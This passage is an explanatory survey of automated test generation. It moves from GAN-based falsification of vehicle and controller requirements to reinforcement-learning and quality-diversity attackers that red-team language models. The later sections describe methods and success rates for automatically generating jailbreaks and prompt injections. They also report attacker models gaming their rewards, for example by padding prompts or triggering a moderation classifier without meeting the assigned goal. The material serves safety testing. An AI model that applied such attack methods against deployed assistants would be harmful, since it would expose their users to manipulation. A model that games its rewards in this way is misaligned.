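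The GAN's tests can only be as varied as the tests it imitates. If every low-scoring test so far has a sharp left bend, a generator that produces only sharp left bends is imitating them correctly. WOGAN has no rule that selects tests for being different from one another. Peltomäki and Porres see this as an advantage because nobody has to define "different" for each new system. However, variety then depends on what the early random tests find, and on any random tests that WOGAN adds later.

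WOGAN keeps a surrogate, but only to filter candidates, using the same rising threshold as OGAN. The surrogate does not need to be very accurate during training. When Peltomäki and Porres replaced its predictions with real measurements, without counting them against the test budget, the generators were no better. Replacing the predictions with random guesses made the generators worse on three of the transmission requirements and left them about the same on the rest.

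For the lane-keeping car, each round of training took less than a tenth of a second. Finding a valid road took longer, about 3 seconds per test for roads with five curvature values and 9 seconds for roads with nine, because many of the roads the generator produced were invalid.

### Requirements with several parts

A car may be required to keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The robustness of an "and" requirement is the smaller of its two parts' values, so the combined score reflects only the part nearer to failing. Suppose the car can reach 119 but never 120, while an unusual sequence of throttle settings would push the engine over its limit. A generator trained on the combined score may keep producing runs that approach 120 and never try the sequence that breaks the engine limit.

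One remedy is to train a separate generator and surrogate for each part. With ten parts, however, training all of them in every round takes ten times as long, and they have to share the same budget of runs. Peltomäki and Porres mention a version of OGAN that uses a **multi-armed bandit**, a rule that gives more tries to the options that look promising and still tries the others occasionally. At each step, the bandit picks one part of the requirement, and only that part's generator trains. In experiments, this version needed fewer runs to find a failure than using one generator for the whole requirement or training every generator at every step.

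The outcome depends on how the rule defines "promising". If the definition were based only on the lowest score so far, the speed limit in the example would still get most of the runs, because 119 is so close to 120.

### How the search goes wrong

The surrogate is least reliable where it has few results to learn from. One mistake it can make there is to predict a failure where the system is safe, which shows up as a run of tests with predictions near 0 and measured values well above it. A few such tests are normal and even useful, since each one corrects the surrogate, but if they continue round after round, the surrogate is not learning.

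The opposite mistake, where the surrogate predicts that a failing region is safe, is harder to notice because the generator then avoids that region and no run shows the error. Only tests chosen without the surrogate can reveal it. With the larger budget of 1,500 runs, OGAN chose about a quarter of its tests at random, 75 at the start and the rest scattered through the search. WOGAN's filter can cause the same problem after training. On a fuel-control requirement, Peltomäki and Porres drew 1,500 tests from each of 50 trained generators. The filter reduced the share of these 1,500-test samples that contained a failure from 96% to 42%, because the surrogate was inaccurate for scores close to 0. Drawing some tests without the filter is an easy way to check for this.

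The search can also settle in a **local minimum**, a region where every small change to a test raises the score, although lower scores exist elsewhere. The predictions then match the measurements, and both stop falling before they reach 0. This may have happened to OGAN on the speed limit of 120, where random training data did better, but Peltomäki and Porres do not give a cause. A system with no failures looks the same. Repeating the search from different random tests can help to distinguish the two cases. If the repetitions end at clearly different lowest scores, at least some of them were stuck.

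The surrogate cannot learn which tests are better if they all have the same robustness value. One of the test systems is a pacemaker whose requirement depends on a count of heart paces, so its robustness takes only a few values. If all the best tests have the same robustness, WOGAN imitates them and may never find a test with a lower value. Peltomäki and Porres left the pacemaker out of their WOGAN experiments for this reason. OGAN, which does not imitate earlier tests, usually found a failure in the pacemaker.

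A score can also be nearly flat because of its scale. For one requirement on the gap between two cars in a line of five, 10,000 random tests all scored about 0.008 or less. The surrogate's average error rounded to 0.00, but only because the scores varied so little. Neither OGAN nor WOGAN ever found a test that broke this requirement, while FORESEE, a rival tool that calculates robustness differently, usually did. Plotting the scores of the initial random tests would reveal this kind of problem before any training.

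When a score is flat, the best solution is often to use a better score. The share of the lane-keeping car's body outside the lane is 0 whenever the car is fully inside, whether it is centred or almost touching the line. *WOGAN at the SBFT 2023 Tool Competition* describes a later version that combines this share with the car's distance from the centre of the lane, which still varies when the share is 0.

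Mode collapse shows up as a growing number of failures that all belong to the same few groups. A narrow set of tests doesn't prove collapse, because the failures themselves may be confined to a small region. On one of the systems, a fighter jet's collision-avoidance software with three angles describing each test, WOGAN's tests fell into far fewer groups than random tests did. Peltomäki and Porres attribute this to WOGAN concentrating on a small part of an already small input space. The occasional random runs can also help distinguish the two cases. If they keep finding low-scoring tests unlike any the generator produces, the generator is missing part of what it should cover.

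## Training a language model to write tests for another model

A language model can usually answer a short prompt within seconds and can process many prompts at once, so testers can run far more tests than they could with a driving simulator. Most prompt generators learn directly from measured scores instead of using a surrogate.

In each round, the generator writes a batch of prompts, the frozen target answers them, and the scorer grades the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes prompts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, so training makes the first prompt more likely with a weight of 0.6 and each of the others less likely with a weight of 0.2. Because one network generates all the prompts, similar prompts also become more or less likely. Training the generator requires only the scores, not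 access to the target's internals.

### More failures, less variety

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried four methods on a chatbot built from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. "Red teaming" means looking for ways to make a system misbehave. Gopher also wrote the tests, and a smaller version of it judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive.

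"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first generated questions without any training, by having Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million different questions, 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply. The next method put five of the earlier questions into Gopher's prompt as examples. A question whose reply scored 0.9 for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. This raised the rate of offensive replies and kept the variety of questions about the same. Training Gopher to imitate the questions that had drawn offensive replies gave a similar rate with less variety.

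The fourth method trained the imitating model further with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had rewarded asking what someone would do if they were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those of paid human testers.

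The trade-off also appears with models newer than Gopher. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an attacker trained from Qwen3-8B had an average success rate of 85% on the kinds of goal it was trained on, compared with 34% for the model before this training. On other kinds of goal, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%. The trained attackers' successful attacks were also slightly less varied on average.

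### Why training narrows the tests

If p(x) is the probability that the generator writes prompt x, and R(x) is the chance that the target fails on it, the expected reward is

Σ p(x) · R(x)

This is an average of the R values, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the generator reaches that maximum by always writing the prompt with the highest R. Suppose three prompts cause failures 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. An even mix scores 0.85, while repeating the first scores 0.90. If all three worked equally well, a mix would score the same as repeating any one of them. Training would then tend to settle on whichever prompt happened to succeed early, since each success makes the generator more likely to write that prompt again.

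The usual correction adds a reward for novelty and subtracts a penalty for drifting from ordinary text:

average failure reward + λ · novelty − β · drift

Novelty is high when a test differs from earlier ones. Drift is the average of log(p(x) / p_ref(x)), where p(x) is the language model's current probability of writing prompt x and p_ref(x) is its probability before it was trained to attack. Without the drift penalty, the generator could get novelty rewards for gibberish. The weights λ and β set how much each part counts.

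In the made-up example below, novelty is one minus the average similarity to earlier tests, and β is 0.01. The "repeater" always writes one prompt, while the "mixer" chooses evenly among ten prompts that have nothing in common. The original model writes each of these prompts with probability e⁻²⁰. The "ordinary" generator is the original model, whose questions are all different and never cause a failure.

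| Generator | Failure rate | Novelty | Drift | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 0.90 | 0 | 20 | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mixer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 17.7 | 0.52 | **0.97** | 5.92 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | **6.00** |

The repeater wins with no bonus. The mixer wins with a moderate bonus, but a very large one favours the model that never finds a failure. The drift penalty helps the mixer a little against the repeater, because always writing the same prompt departs from ordinary text, but here it isn't enough to change the winner.

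### Rewarding novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used two novelty rewards. One is based on **Self-BLEU**, which measures how many short word sequences a test shares with other tests. The other uses **embeddings**, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward is higher if a test's embedding points in a different direction from those of earlier tests. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for being less predictable.

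The generator was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was very small even at the time. On a target that continued film reviews, the novelty rewards produced more varied tests than plain reinforcement learning and about as many failures. On two instruction-following targets, they produced both more varied tests and more failures, perhaps because the generator explored more before it converged.

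Simpler fixes were less effective. With a stronger drift penalty, the generator produced more varied tests but found fewer failures. Sampling more randomly from the generator also increased variety, but much less than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone made little difference, which makes sense because it doesn't take earlier tests into account, so a generator can be quite unpredictable and still repeat them.

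Hong and colleagues also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 chat, a model trained to avoid such replies. But in all four examples in the main text, the question is harmless and the reply is a polite, sometimes silly refusal. One refusal included the claim that college football is not a real activity. The classifier gave these four replies a 51% to 94% probability of being toxic, so at least some of the 196 are probably scoring mistakes.

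Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, later tried novelty-rewarded training against the same Llama 2 model with a different scorer, the safety classifier Llama Guard. None of the 10,000 prompts they sampled scored above 0.2. They used a new generator, so this result doesn't directly recheck the 196 prompts, but it adds to the doubt.

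*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on the history of earlier tests encourage variety at first, but that this effect weakens as training continues.

### When rewording counts as variety

Self-BLEU and embedding distance are also the usual ways to report variety, and a generator can do well on both while using one tactic.

Word overlap and embedding distance can fail to show whether two tests use the same tactic. Suppose a shop's chatbot must not grant refunds without a receipt. One test falsely claims that a manager has approved the refund, and another makes the same claim about head office in different words. They share few words, but both rely on false authority. A third test that uses false authority to ask for another customer's address will probably have an embedding far from the other two because the topic has changed. Changing names, settings and incidental details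 can also add distance. A test that asks for the refund as part of a story uses a new tactic, but its embedding may be close to the first test's because both are about refunds.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compared three attackers trained identically except for how their output was kept random. After 200 training steps, each attacker wrote eight attacks for every test goal. The study measured the attacks' word overlap and embedding distance, and people also read them. The two methods for adding randomness mostly changed the phrasing, and the attackers still settled on a few tactics.

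A tester can instead measure **coverage** by sorting the tests into kinds and counting the kinds that appear. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but it requires a list of kinds and a reliable way to sort. A new tactic that isn't on the list won't be counted. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the whole distribution of attacks alongside their success rate, which would also reveal a generator that tries ten tactics but uses one 95% of the time.

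### Separate goals and repeated attempts

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separate choosing goals from learning to achieve them. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the scorer. For a prompt injection, a goal might be to make the target add an irrelevant link to its answer, and the question would be whether the answer contains one. The generator then learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. Because the list already provides varied goals, the generator only has to find varied ways to achieve them.

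To get that, they had the generator make five attempts at each goal in a row. It could see its earlier attempts, and each new attempt earned a reward of

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

To make this reward depend on style rather than topic, they removed the part of each attack's embedding that lay along the embeddings of the goals. In the shop example, this would remove much of the similarity that comes from the tests all being about refunds.

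They multiplied this reward by the others instead of adding them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty gets the same sum as one that scores 0.5 for both, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. The generator therefore can't make up for repeating itself by succeeding more often. They also needed a length penalty, because padding an attack with arbitrary text easily made it look new.

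The table shows their results for getting unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Success is the share of attacks whose answers a moderation classifier flagged, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. Both variety measures use embeddings, and higher values mean more variety.

| Method | Overall variety | Style variety | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
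| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, five attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, five attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Curiosity rewards raised the style measure to four times that of plain reinforcement learning, but Beutel and colleagues found the resulting attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". The success rate with curiosity rewards also varied widely between runs, with an error of ±42 percentage points.

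Their own method has a weakness that the table doesn't show. When they checked whether attacks achieved their assigned goals, the success rate fell to 15% for the single-attempt version and 3% for the versions with five attempts. The success part of the reward was the average of the goal score and the moderation score, so an attack unrelated to its goal could still get half of it by triggering the moderation classifier. The generators mostly produced attacks of this kind, so much of the variety in the goals was missing from the attacks.

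The results for prompt injection were clearer because success was measured only by the question specific to each goal. The full method succeeded in 35% of attempts with a style variety of 0.62, compared with 2% and 0.78 for prompting alone. Leaving out the focus on style raised success to 42% but cut style variety to 0.50.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach is to change what training aims for. Generative flow networks, or **GFlowNets**, learn to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

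p(x) = R(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If three prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ideal generator writes them 50%, 44% and 6% of the time, while ordinary reinforcement learning would push the first towards 100%. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so training treats Z as one more number to learn and reduces

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

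If this is zero for every prompt, the probabilities are exactly proportional to the rewards.

In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward combines how toxic the target's replies are with how likely the prompt is as ordinary text. A temperature setting controls how sharply the reward favours the most effective prompts. Raising the three rewards above to the tenth power, for example, would change the shares to about 76%, 24% and almost nothing. Lee and colleagues found the temperature hard to tune because, depending on its value, the generator lost either much of its variety or much of its success.

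So they added a second stage. They collected every prompt from the first stage that passed thresholds for both toxicity and naturalness, then trained the original language model to imitate those prompts. Each prompt counts equally in this training, whatever its reward. With Llama 2 chat as the target, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second took two. Plain reinforcement learning took more than five days.

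They then trained several generators against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tried 1,024 prompts from each on ten other models. Each percentage is the share of prompts that got a toxic reply.

| Generator | Gemma-2b-it | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% on all |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 4% to 44% |
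| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 23% to 77% |

Plain reinforcement learning has the best result in the Gemma column, but its prompts were almost identical, so the other ten models in effect faced a single test, which worked on one of them. Trying the tests on other models is a useful check on variety because it doesn't depend on a similarity measure, though tests can also fail to transfer because the models have different weaknesses.

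*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes GFlowNets as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, which noisy scores make worse. The paper's remedy is to compare prompts in pairs, so that Z cancels out. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the generator should write it twice as often. *DiveR-CT* objects that matching probabilities to rewards gives the generator no incentive to look for kinds of failure it has never seen.

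### Archives sorted by kind of test

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) made coverage part of the search. The method keeps an **archive**, a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for one combination, such as fraud and role play.

In each round, the method picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. If the result is not too similar to its parent, the target answers it, and a judge compares this answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. Whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer is stored in the cell. This approach is called **quality-diversity search**. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores partly because a prompt with the top score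 could not be improved on. Unlike the other generators in this section, the rewriting model is not trained, and the method stores everything it learns in the archive.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 scored about 92% of the prompts in the archive as successful against two Llama chat models. This figure can't be compared directly with the success rates of trained generators, because the search had already discarded the losing prompts. Reusing prompts across cells was important, since the search did worse when it wrote new prompts from scratch or reworked prompts only within their own cell.

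The rule against near-copies of the parent discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, success rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search put much the same effective prompt into many cells. Coverage would not reveal this, since all 100 cells can still be full. Coverage also measures what the rewriting model was asked to write, because the method assigns each prompt to a cell in advance and has no classifier to check that it belongs there.

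An archive also can't show gaps outside its categories. If none of the ten styles involves spreading a request over several messages, you can't tell from a full grid whether that would work.

### Recombining known tactics

Safety teams have large collections of harmful requests and of tactics for getting past a model's safeguards. WildTeaming, an earlier method, combines these at random and has a language model write an attack from each combination. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a learned one. Its 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics make about 672 million possible pairs of one request and one tactic, and the experiment was limited to 10,000 trials.

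The part that learns is a network with only 2,201 weights. In each trial, it predicts how likely each of 500 random combinations is to succeed and how uncertain each prediction is. The method then draws a random number for each combination from a bell curve centred on the prediction, with the uncertainty as its spread, and picks the combination with the highest number. A combination with a prediction of 0.3 and a spread of 0.3 beats one with a prediction of 0.5 and a spread of 0.05 about a quarter of the time, so uncertain combinations get some trials. A combination that succeeds can't be used again, so the network has to learn what successful combinations have in common. It can do this because it receives them as embeddings, in which related requests are close together.

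Zymet and colleagues tested one version that explores more and one that exploits its successes more. These are the results against Llama-3-70B:

| Choice of combinations | Successful tests out of 10,000 | Different requests | Different tactics | Average similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.146 |
| Exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.152 |
| Exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.240 |

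The exploring version found more failures than random choice with almost no loss of variety. The exploiting version found five times as many as random choice, but it reused each successful request about four times on average, with different tactics. It would suit someone who wants to know which topics the target handles badly, but the 4,500 successes clearly represent fewer than 4,500 separate faults.

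On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, Zymet and colleagues allowed up to 150 attempts at each request and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked. The exploiting version succeeded on 93.4% of requests against Llama-3-70B. The best earlier method in their comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo, had a reported success rate of 67.2%. With so many attempts, the result depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, because a request counts as a success if even one failed attempt is wrongly judged to have worked.

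The method's main limitation is that it only combines requests and tactics that people have already collected. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that methods like AutoDAN-Turbo can learn tactics from scratch.

### Trained attackers against frontier models

Most of the targets so far are open models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models are harder to train against, partly because a generator that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. If 1.9% of attempts succeed and the generator makes eight attempts at a goal, all eight fail about 86% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same score, so training can't favor one over another.

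In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker for prompt injections trains on a curriculum of successive targets. When it reached GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, it succeeded in 1.9% of single attempts and within ten attempts in 6.1% of cases. Further training against Terra raised the ten-attempt success rate to 45.0%.

The study lacked the resources to train an attacker against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the same family, so it tested the attacker trained against Terra on Sol without further training. The attacker succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts and, when given ten attempts, in 7.3% of cases. The ten-attempt rate was 16.7% on tasks involving GitHub, a code-sharing site, but 2.5% on everyday tasks. These low rates are weak evidence that Sol would resist an attacker trained against it, because Terra looked about as safe before the attacker was trained against it.

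Getting varied attacks is still a problem with recent target models. *CoFiBreak* (2026) trains an attacker to hold multi-turn conversations and rewards it for covering more tactics and for varying the content in ways that don't depend on the harmful request. Across several frontier models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful tactics as the strongest rival method. But it counts tactics from a fixed list and can't add new ones during training.

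*PIPETTE* (2026) found that earlier attackers could earn their variety rewards by rewording a few tactics, and that their coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing during training. It gives its own attacker a bonus for tactics that a dictionary of past successes does not yet cover. The dictionary has to keep growing, because otherwise the attacker could keep earning the bonus for the same tactic.

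Training the target as well does not seem to prevent the narrowing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the target only delayed the narrowing, and that the difference between attackers facing updated and frozen targets had disappeared by the 24th iteration.

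## Comparing learned generators with random and hand-written tests

A learned generator takes more computing time than random testing and more work to set up than hand-written tests. It is worth using if it finds faults that the other two would miss given the same computing time and work.

A fair comparison gives every method the same system, input ranges, scorer and budget. The budget has to include the runs a generator learns from as well as those it makes afterwards, and preferably the computing time for training. Each method also needs many repeats with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), because any single search can do well by chance. Near-copies of a failing test should count as one failure, since otherwise a generator that keeps producing almost the same test could win.

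Peltomäki and Porres chose OGAN's learning rates by trying different values on the same problems they then used to evaluate it. This gave OGAN an advantage over random testing, which had no learning rates to tune, although using one setting for all the problems limited that advantage. OGAN's reported budgets also leave out the tuning runs.

### How far random testing gets

If each random test has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, n runs find at least one failure with probability

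1 − (1 − p)^n

If a random test has a 0.1% chance (p) of finding a failure, a batch of 1,000 tests contains one failure on average. Some batches contain two or three, though, so only about 63% contain any. A 95% chance of finding a failure takes roughly 3/p runs, which is 3,000 here and 30,000 for a failure ten times rarer. At 30 seconds per run, roughly what the lane-keeping car needs, 3,000 runs take 25 hours and 30,000 take more than ten days. Random tests don't depend on one another's results, so a tester with 100 simulators can run 100 at once, but a generator that learns after every run is harder to run in parallel.

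The formula fits real data fairly well. On a fuel-control requirement, 42% of Peltomäki and Porres's 300-run random searches found a failure. That implies a p of about 0.18%, from which the formula predicts that 93% of 1,500-run searches would find one. In their later experiments with WOGAN, they drew 50 random samples of 1,500 tests for the same requirement, and 90% contained a failure.

### When learning pays for itself

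OGAN's first 75 tests are random. If a random test has a 5% chance of failing (p = 5%), those 75 tests have a 98% chance of finding a failure, so the search usually ends before OGAN has trained anything. If p is 0.1%, they have only a 7% chance. If OGAN's later tests then failed 2% of the time, a search of 300 runs would have a 99% chance of finding a failure, compared with 26% for random testing.

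Counted in runs, a generator that starts this way loses to random testing only if its later tests are worse than random ones. Counted in hours, it also has to make up for the training time. If p is the failure rate of random tests and g is the failure rate of the generator's tests, the generator finds more failures per hour when

g / p > (run time + training time) / run time

On the simulated car transmission, OGAN spent 1.2 seconds training for each 0.7-second run, so its tests had to fail about 2.7 times as often as random ones to find as many failures in the same time. If a run took 30 seconds, they would only have to fail 4% more often.

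Random testing is hard for OGAN to beat on time when the system under test is the jet's collision-avoidance software, because a run takes less than a tenth of a second. OGAN's searches took 334 seconds on average and succeeded 36% of the time. Random testing could do about 4,000 runs in 334 seconds. In the WOGAN experiments, random testing found three failures in 75,000 runs, so it would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one in 4,000. OGAN therefore probably finds failures faster even here, although an estimate based on three failures is rough.

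### OGAN against random tests

Peltomäki and Porres ran 50 searches with each method on every problem, stopping each search at the first failure or after 300 runs. The averages below include only successful searches.

| Requirement | Random: success | OGAN: success | Random: average runs to failure | OGAN: average runs to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed stays below 120 for 20 units of time | 0% | 82% | – | 119 |
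| Car: speed does not stay between 50 and 60 from time 10 to 30 | 12% | 48% | 68 | 159 |
| Car: if the engine stays below 2,700 rpm, speed stays below 50 | 4% | 92% | 226 | 120 |
| Car: if the engine stays below 4,500 rpm, speed stays below 80 | 86% | 88% | 103 | 106 |
| Fuel control settles after a sharp throttle change | 42% | 100% | 127 | 77 |
| Jet does not hit the ground | 0% | 36% | – | 183 |
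| Pacemaker keeps its pace count within limits | 32% | 92% | 145 | 156 |
| Magnet settles near its target, narrow margin | 86% | 98% | 86 | 76 |
| Magnet settles near its target, wide margin | 0% | 24% | – | 169 |
| Five cars in a line, easier requirement | 100% | 100% | 24 | 26 |
| Five cars in a line, harder requirement | 0% | 0% | – | – |

OGAN did best where failures were rare but some tests came measurably closer to failing than others. On the easier five-car requirement, both methods usually found a failure within the 75 random tests. On the car's 4,500 rpm requirement, the success rates were almost equal, but OGAN's searches took 269 seconds on average, compared with 92 for random testing, so random testing was the better choice.

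Random testing is a good choice more often than this table suggests. Peltomäki and Porres took most of the problems from ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that look for violations of requirements, and left out the easy ones. Nine of the competition's requirements were so easy that random testing violated them in more than half of its searches of only 75 runs each. An engineer with a new system doesn't know whether its requirements are this easy, but a short batch of random tests can help find out, and a learned generator can reuse the results as training data.

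### Counting searches that never succeed

The average number of runs to a failure can be misleading when many searches find none, because it leaves those searches out. On the requirement about speeds between 50 and 60, random testing averaged 68 runs and OGAN averaged 159, but random testing's average comes from only 6 of its 50 searches. The other 44 used all 300 runs without finding a failure. Counting each of them as 300 would make the average too low, because they would have needed an unknown number of runs beyond 300.

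Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They may know that a patient survived for at least five years, but not for how long in total. They call such an observation **censored** and use **survival analysis** to keep it in the calculation. Peltomäki and Porres, who believed they were the first to apply the method to this kind of search, treat a requirement as surviving until a test breaks it.

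The survival curve S(t) is the probability that a search has found nothing after t runs. The usual estimate, called Kaplan–Meier, is

S(t) = product over runs i up to t of (1 − d_i / n_i)

Here n_i is the number of searches still going just before run i, and d_i is the number that find their first failure on that run. Suppose a tester starts ten searches. Two find a failure on run 50, so the curve drops to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. One of the remaining eight succeeds on run 120, and the curve drops to 0.8 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.7. If three more succeed on run 200 and none after that, the curve ends at 0.7 × (1 − 3/7) = 0.4, which is one minus the 60% success rate.

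The calculation also works when some searches stop early. If a simulator crash ended one search at run 100, only seven searches would be left at run 120, and the curve would drop to 0.8 × (1 − 1/7), or about 0.69. The crashed search would count for the 100 runs it completed.

Peltomäki and Porres compare pairs of methods with the log-rank test. Each time any search finds a failure, the test compares each method's number of successes with the number expected if both methods had the same chance. A large total difference gives a low p-value. The test detected no difference between OGAN and random testing on the car's 4,500 rpm requirement (p = 0.87), the easier five-car requirement (p = 0.74) or the magnet with the narrow margin (p = 0.61). This was not quite a standard use of the test, because it assumes independent groups and the two methods shared their first 75 tests in each repeat.

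They also tried starting OGAN with tests spread more evenly over the input space instead of purely random ones. The difference was significant on only one of 14 problems, the speed limit of 120, where purely random tests did better (p = 0.014). They suspect something about this problem explains the result, but it could also be luck. Even if the starting tests made no difference on any problem, 14 comparisons at the 5% level would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one significant result.

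### OGAN against other search tools

Peltomäki and Porres also compared OGAN with the published results of 11 competition tools, and no tool was best on every requirement. One requirement was that a car stay within a speed limit of 120. In 50 repeats of up to 300 runs each, FALSTAR, which divides the input space into ever smaller parts, found a violation every time, after 33 runs on average. OGAN found one in 82% of repeats, after 119 runs on average. But on another requirement for the same car, FALSTAR never found a violation, while OGAN found one in 96% of repeats.

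Some tools had more access to the system than others. FALSTAR can choose the next part of an input during a run, whereas OGAN fixes the whole input beforehand. A tool called zlscheck has access to the system's internals, and it needed 1.1 runs on average to break the magnet's wide-margin requirement. OGAN, which uses only inputs and scores, broke it in 24% of its searches.

People wrote an extra score for each problem to guide ATheNA's search. In the 2023 competition, with a limit of 1,500 runs, ATheNA crashed the jet in all ten searches, in 151 runs on average. OGAN succeeded in seven of ten and took 612 runs. Writing a score for one problem takes time, but this result suggests that it can help more than a learned generator.

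Ten repeats are too few to distinguish tools with similar success rates. OGAN broke the magnet's wide-margin requirement in seven of its ten searches and a tool called ARIsTEO in five, a difference that Peltomäki and Porres rightly treat as inconclusive. For tools that succeeded ten times out of ten, their method gives a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, which is far too narrow, because a tool that succeeds 74% of the time would have about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row.

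The OGAN paper concludes that OGAN's performance is state of the art. OGAN did about as well as the leading tools on most of the reported problems, but the paper left out two requirements that OGAN could not break and that at most one other tool could.

### Whether WOGAN's failures are different from one another

WOGAN is designed to produce many different failures, so it shouldn't be judged by how many runs it takes to find the first one. Peltomäki and Porres measured variety by sorting its tests into groups of similar inputs and dividing the number of groups by the number of tests. Except in the road problems, two tests could share a group only if every setting differed by no more than about 5%.

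By this measure, WOGAN's tests for the car transmission were as varied as random ones, with both scoring about 1. This tells us little, because two tests with 12 settings almost never match so closely on all of them, so nearly every test forms its own group even if they all cause the same fault. The score is more useful for systems with few settings. For the jet, which has three, it was 0.92 for random tests and 0.52 for WOGAN's. For roads with nine curvature values, where distance was measured between points along the roads, it was 0.37 for random tests and 0.31 for WOGAN's.

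They then counted the groups among the failing tests only. Each trained generator produced 1,500 tests, or 300 for the roads, and random testing produced the same number.

| Requirement | Random: samples with a failure | WOGAN: samples with a failure | Random: groups of failing tests | WOGAN: groups of failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 35 for 4 units of time | 98% | 100% | 4.2 | 451.4 |
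| Car: speed stays below 120 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control settles after a sharp throttle change | 90% | 42% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Jet does not hit the ground | 6% | 0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Magnet settles near its target, narrow margin | 100% | 100% | 11.0 | 25.8 |
| Lane keeping, five curvature values | 100% | 100% | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Lane keeping, nine curvature values | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | 14.3 |

The 451 groups for the car are mostly just 451 failing tests with different settings. All of them could come from one fault, such as a gear change that happens too late. To count faults, an engineer has to find the causes of the failures, for example by fixing one fault and checking which tests still fail.

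Random testing did better than WOGAN on fuel control, where an inaccurate surrogate was filtering out WOGAN's failing tests, and slightly better on the jet. On the speed limit of 120, WOGAN's tests came closer to failing than random ones. A quarter of WOGAN's tests had robustness values of 0.10 or less, compared with 0.27 or less for random tests, but none of WOGAN's tests broke the limit.

These counts also leave out WOGAN's training runs, which were as numerous as the runs in the table. On roads with five curvature values, WOGAN found 7.7 groups in 300 runs after 300 training runs. Random testing found 5.3 groups in 300 runs, so it might have found up to 10.6 in 600. If both methods kept finding groups at these rates, WOGAN's generator would need about 660 runs after training to overtake random testing with the same total number of runs. This comparison understates WOGAN's performance a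 little because its training runs can find failures too. On the first car requirement in the table, the generator's lead is so large that counting the training runs makes little difference.

The software-testing contests SBST 2022, SBFT 2023 and SBFT 2024 counted the tests that WOGAN ran while it was learning. Peltomäki and Porres report that it was among the top tools for testing a simulated self-driving car in 2022 and 2023, and that it ranked first for testing drone flight paths in 2024. WOGAN's training uses no special knowledge of roads or drones, so these results are good evidence that it can compete with tools made for a particular kind of system. The evidence is not completely independent, because Peltomäki also co-wrote the report on the 2023 car contest.

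### What people contribute

People limit which failures a generator can find, even when it writes every test. For the lane-keeping tests they chose a flat field with one empty road, so no generator could discover that the car reacts badly to a cyclist. Someone who has driven in a city would probably think to test with cyclists straight away.

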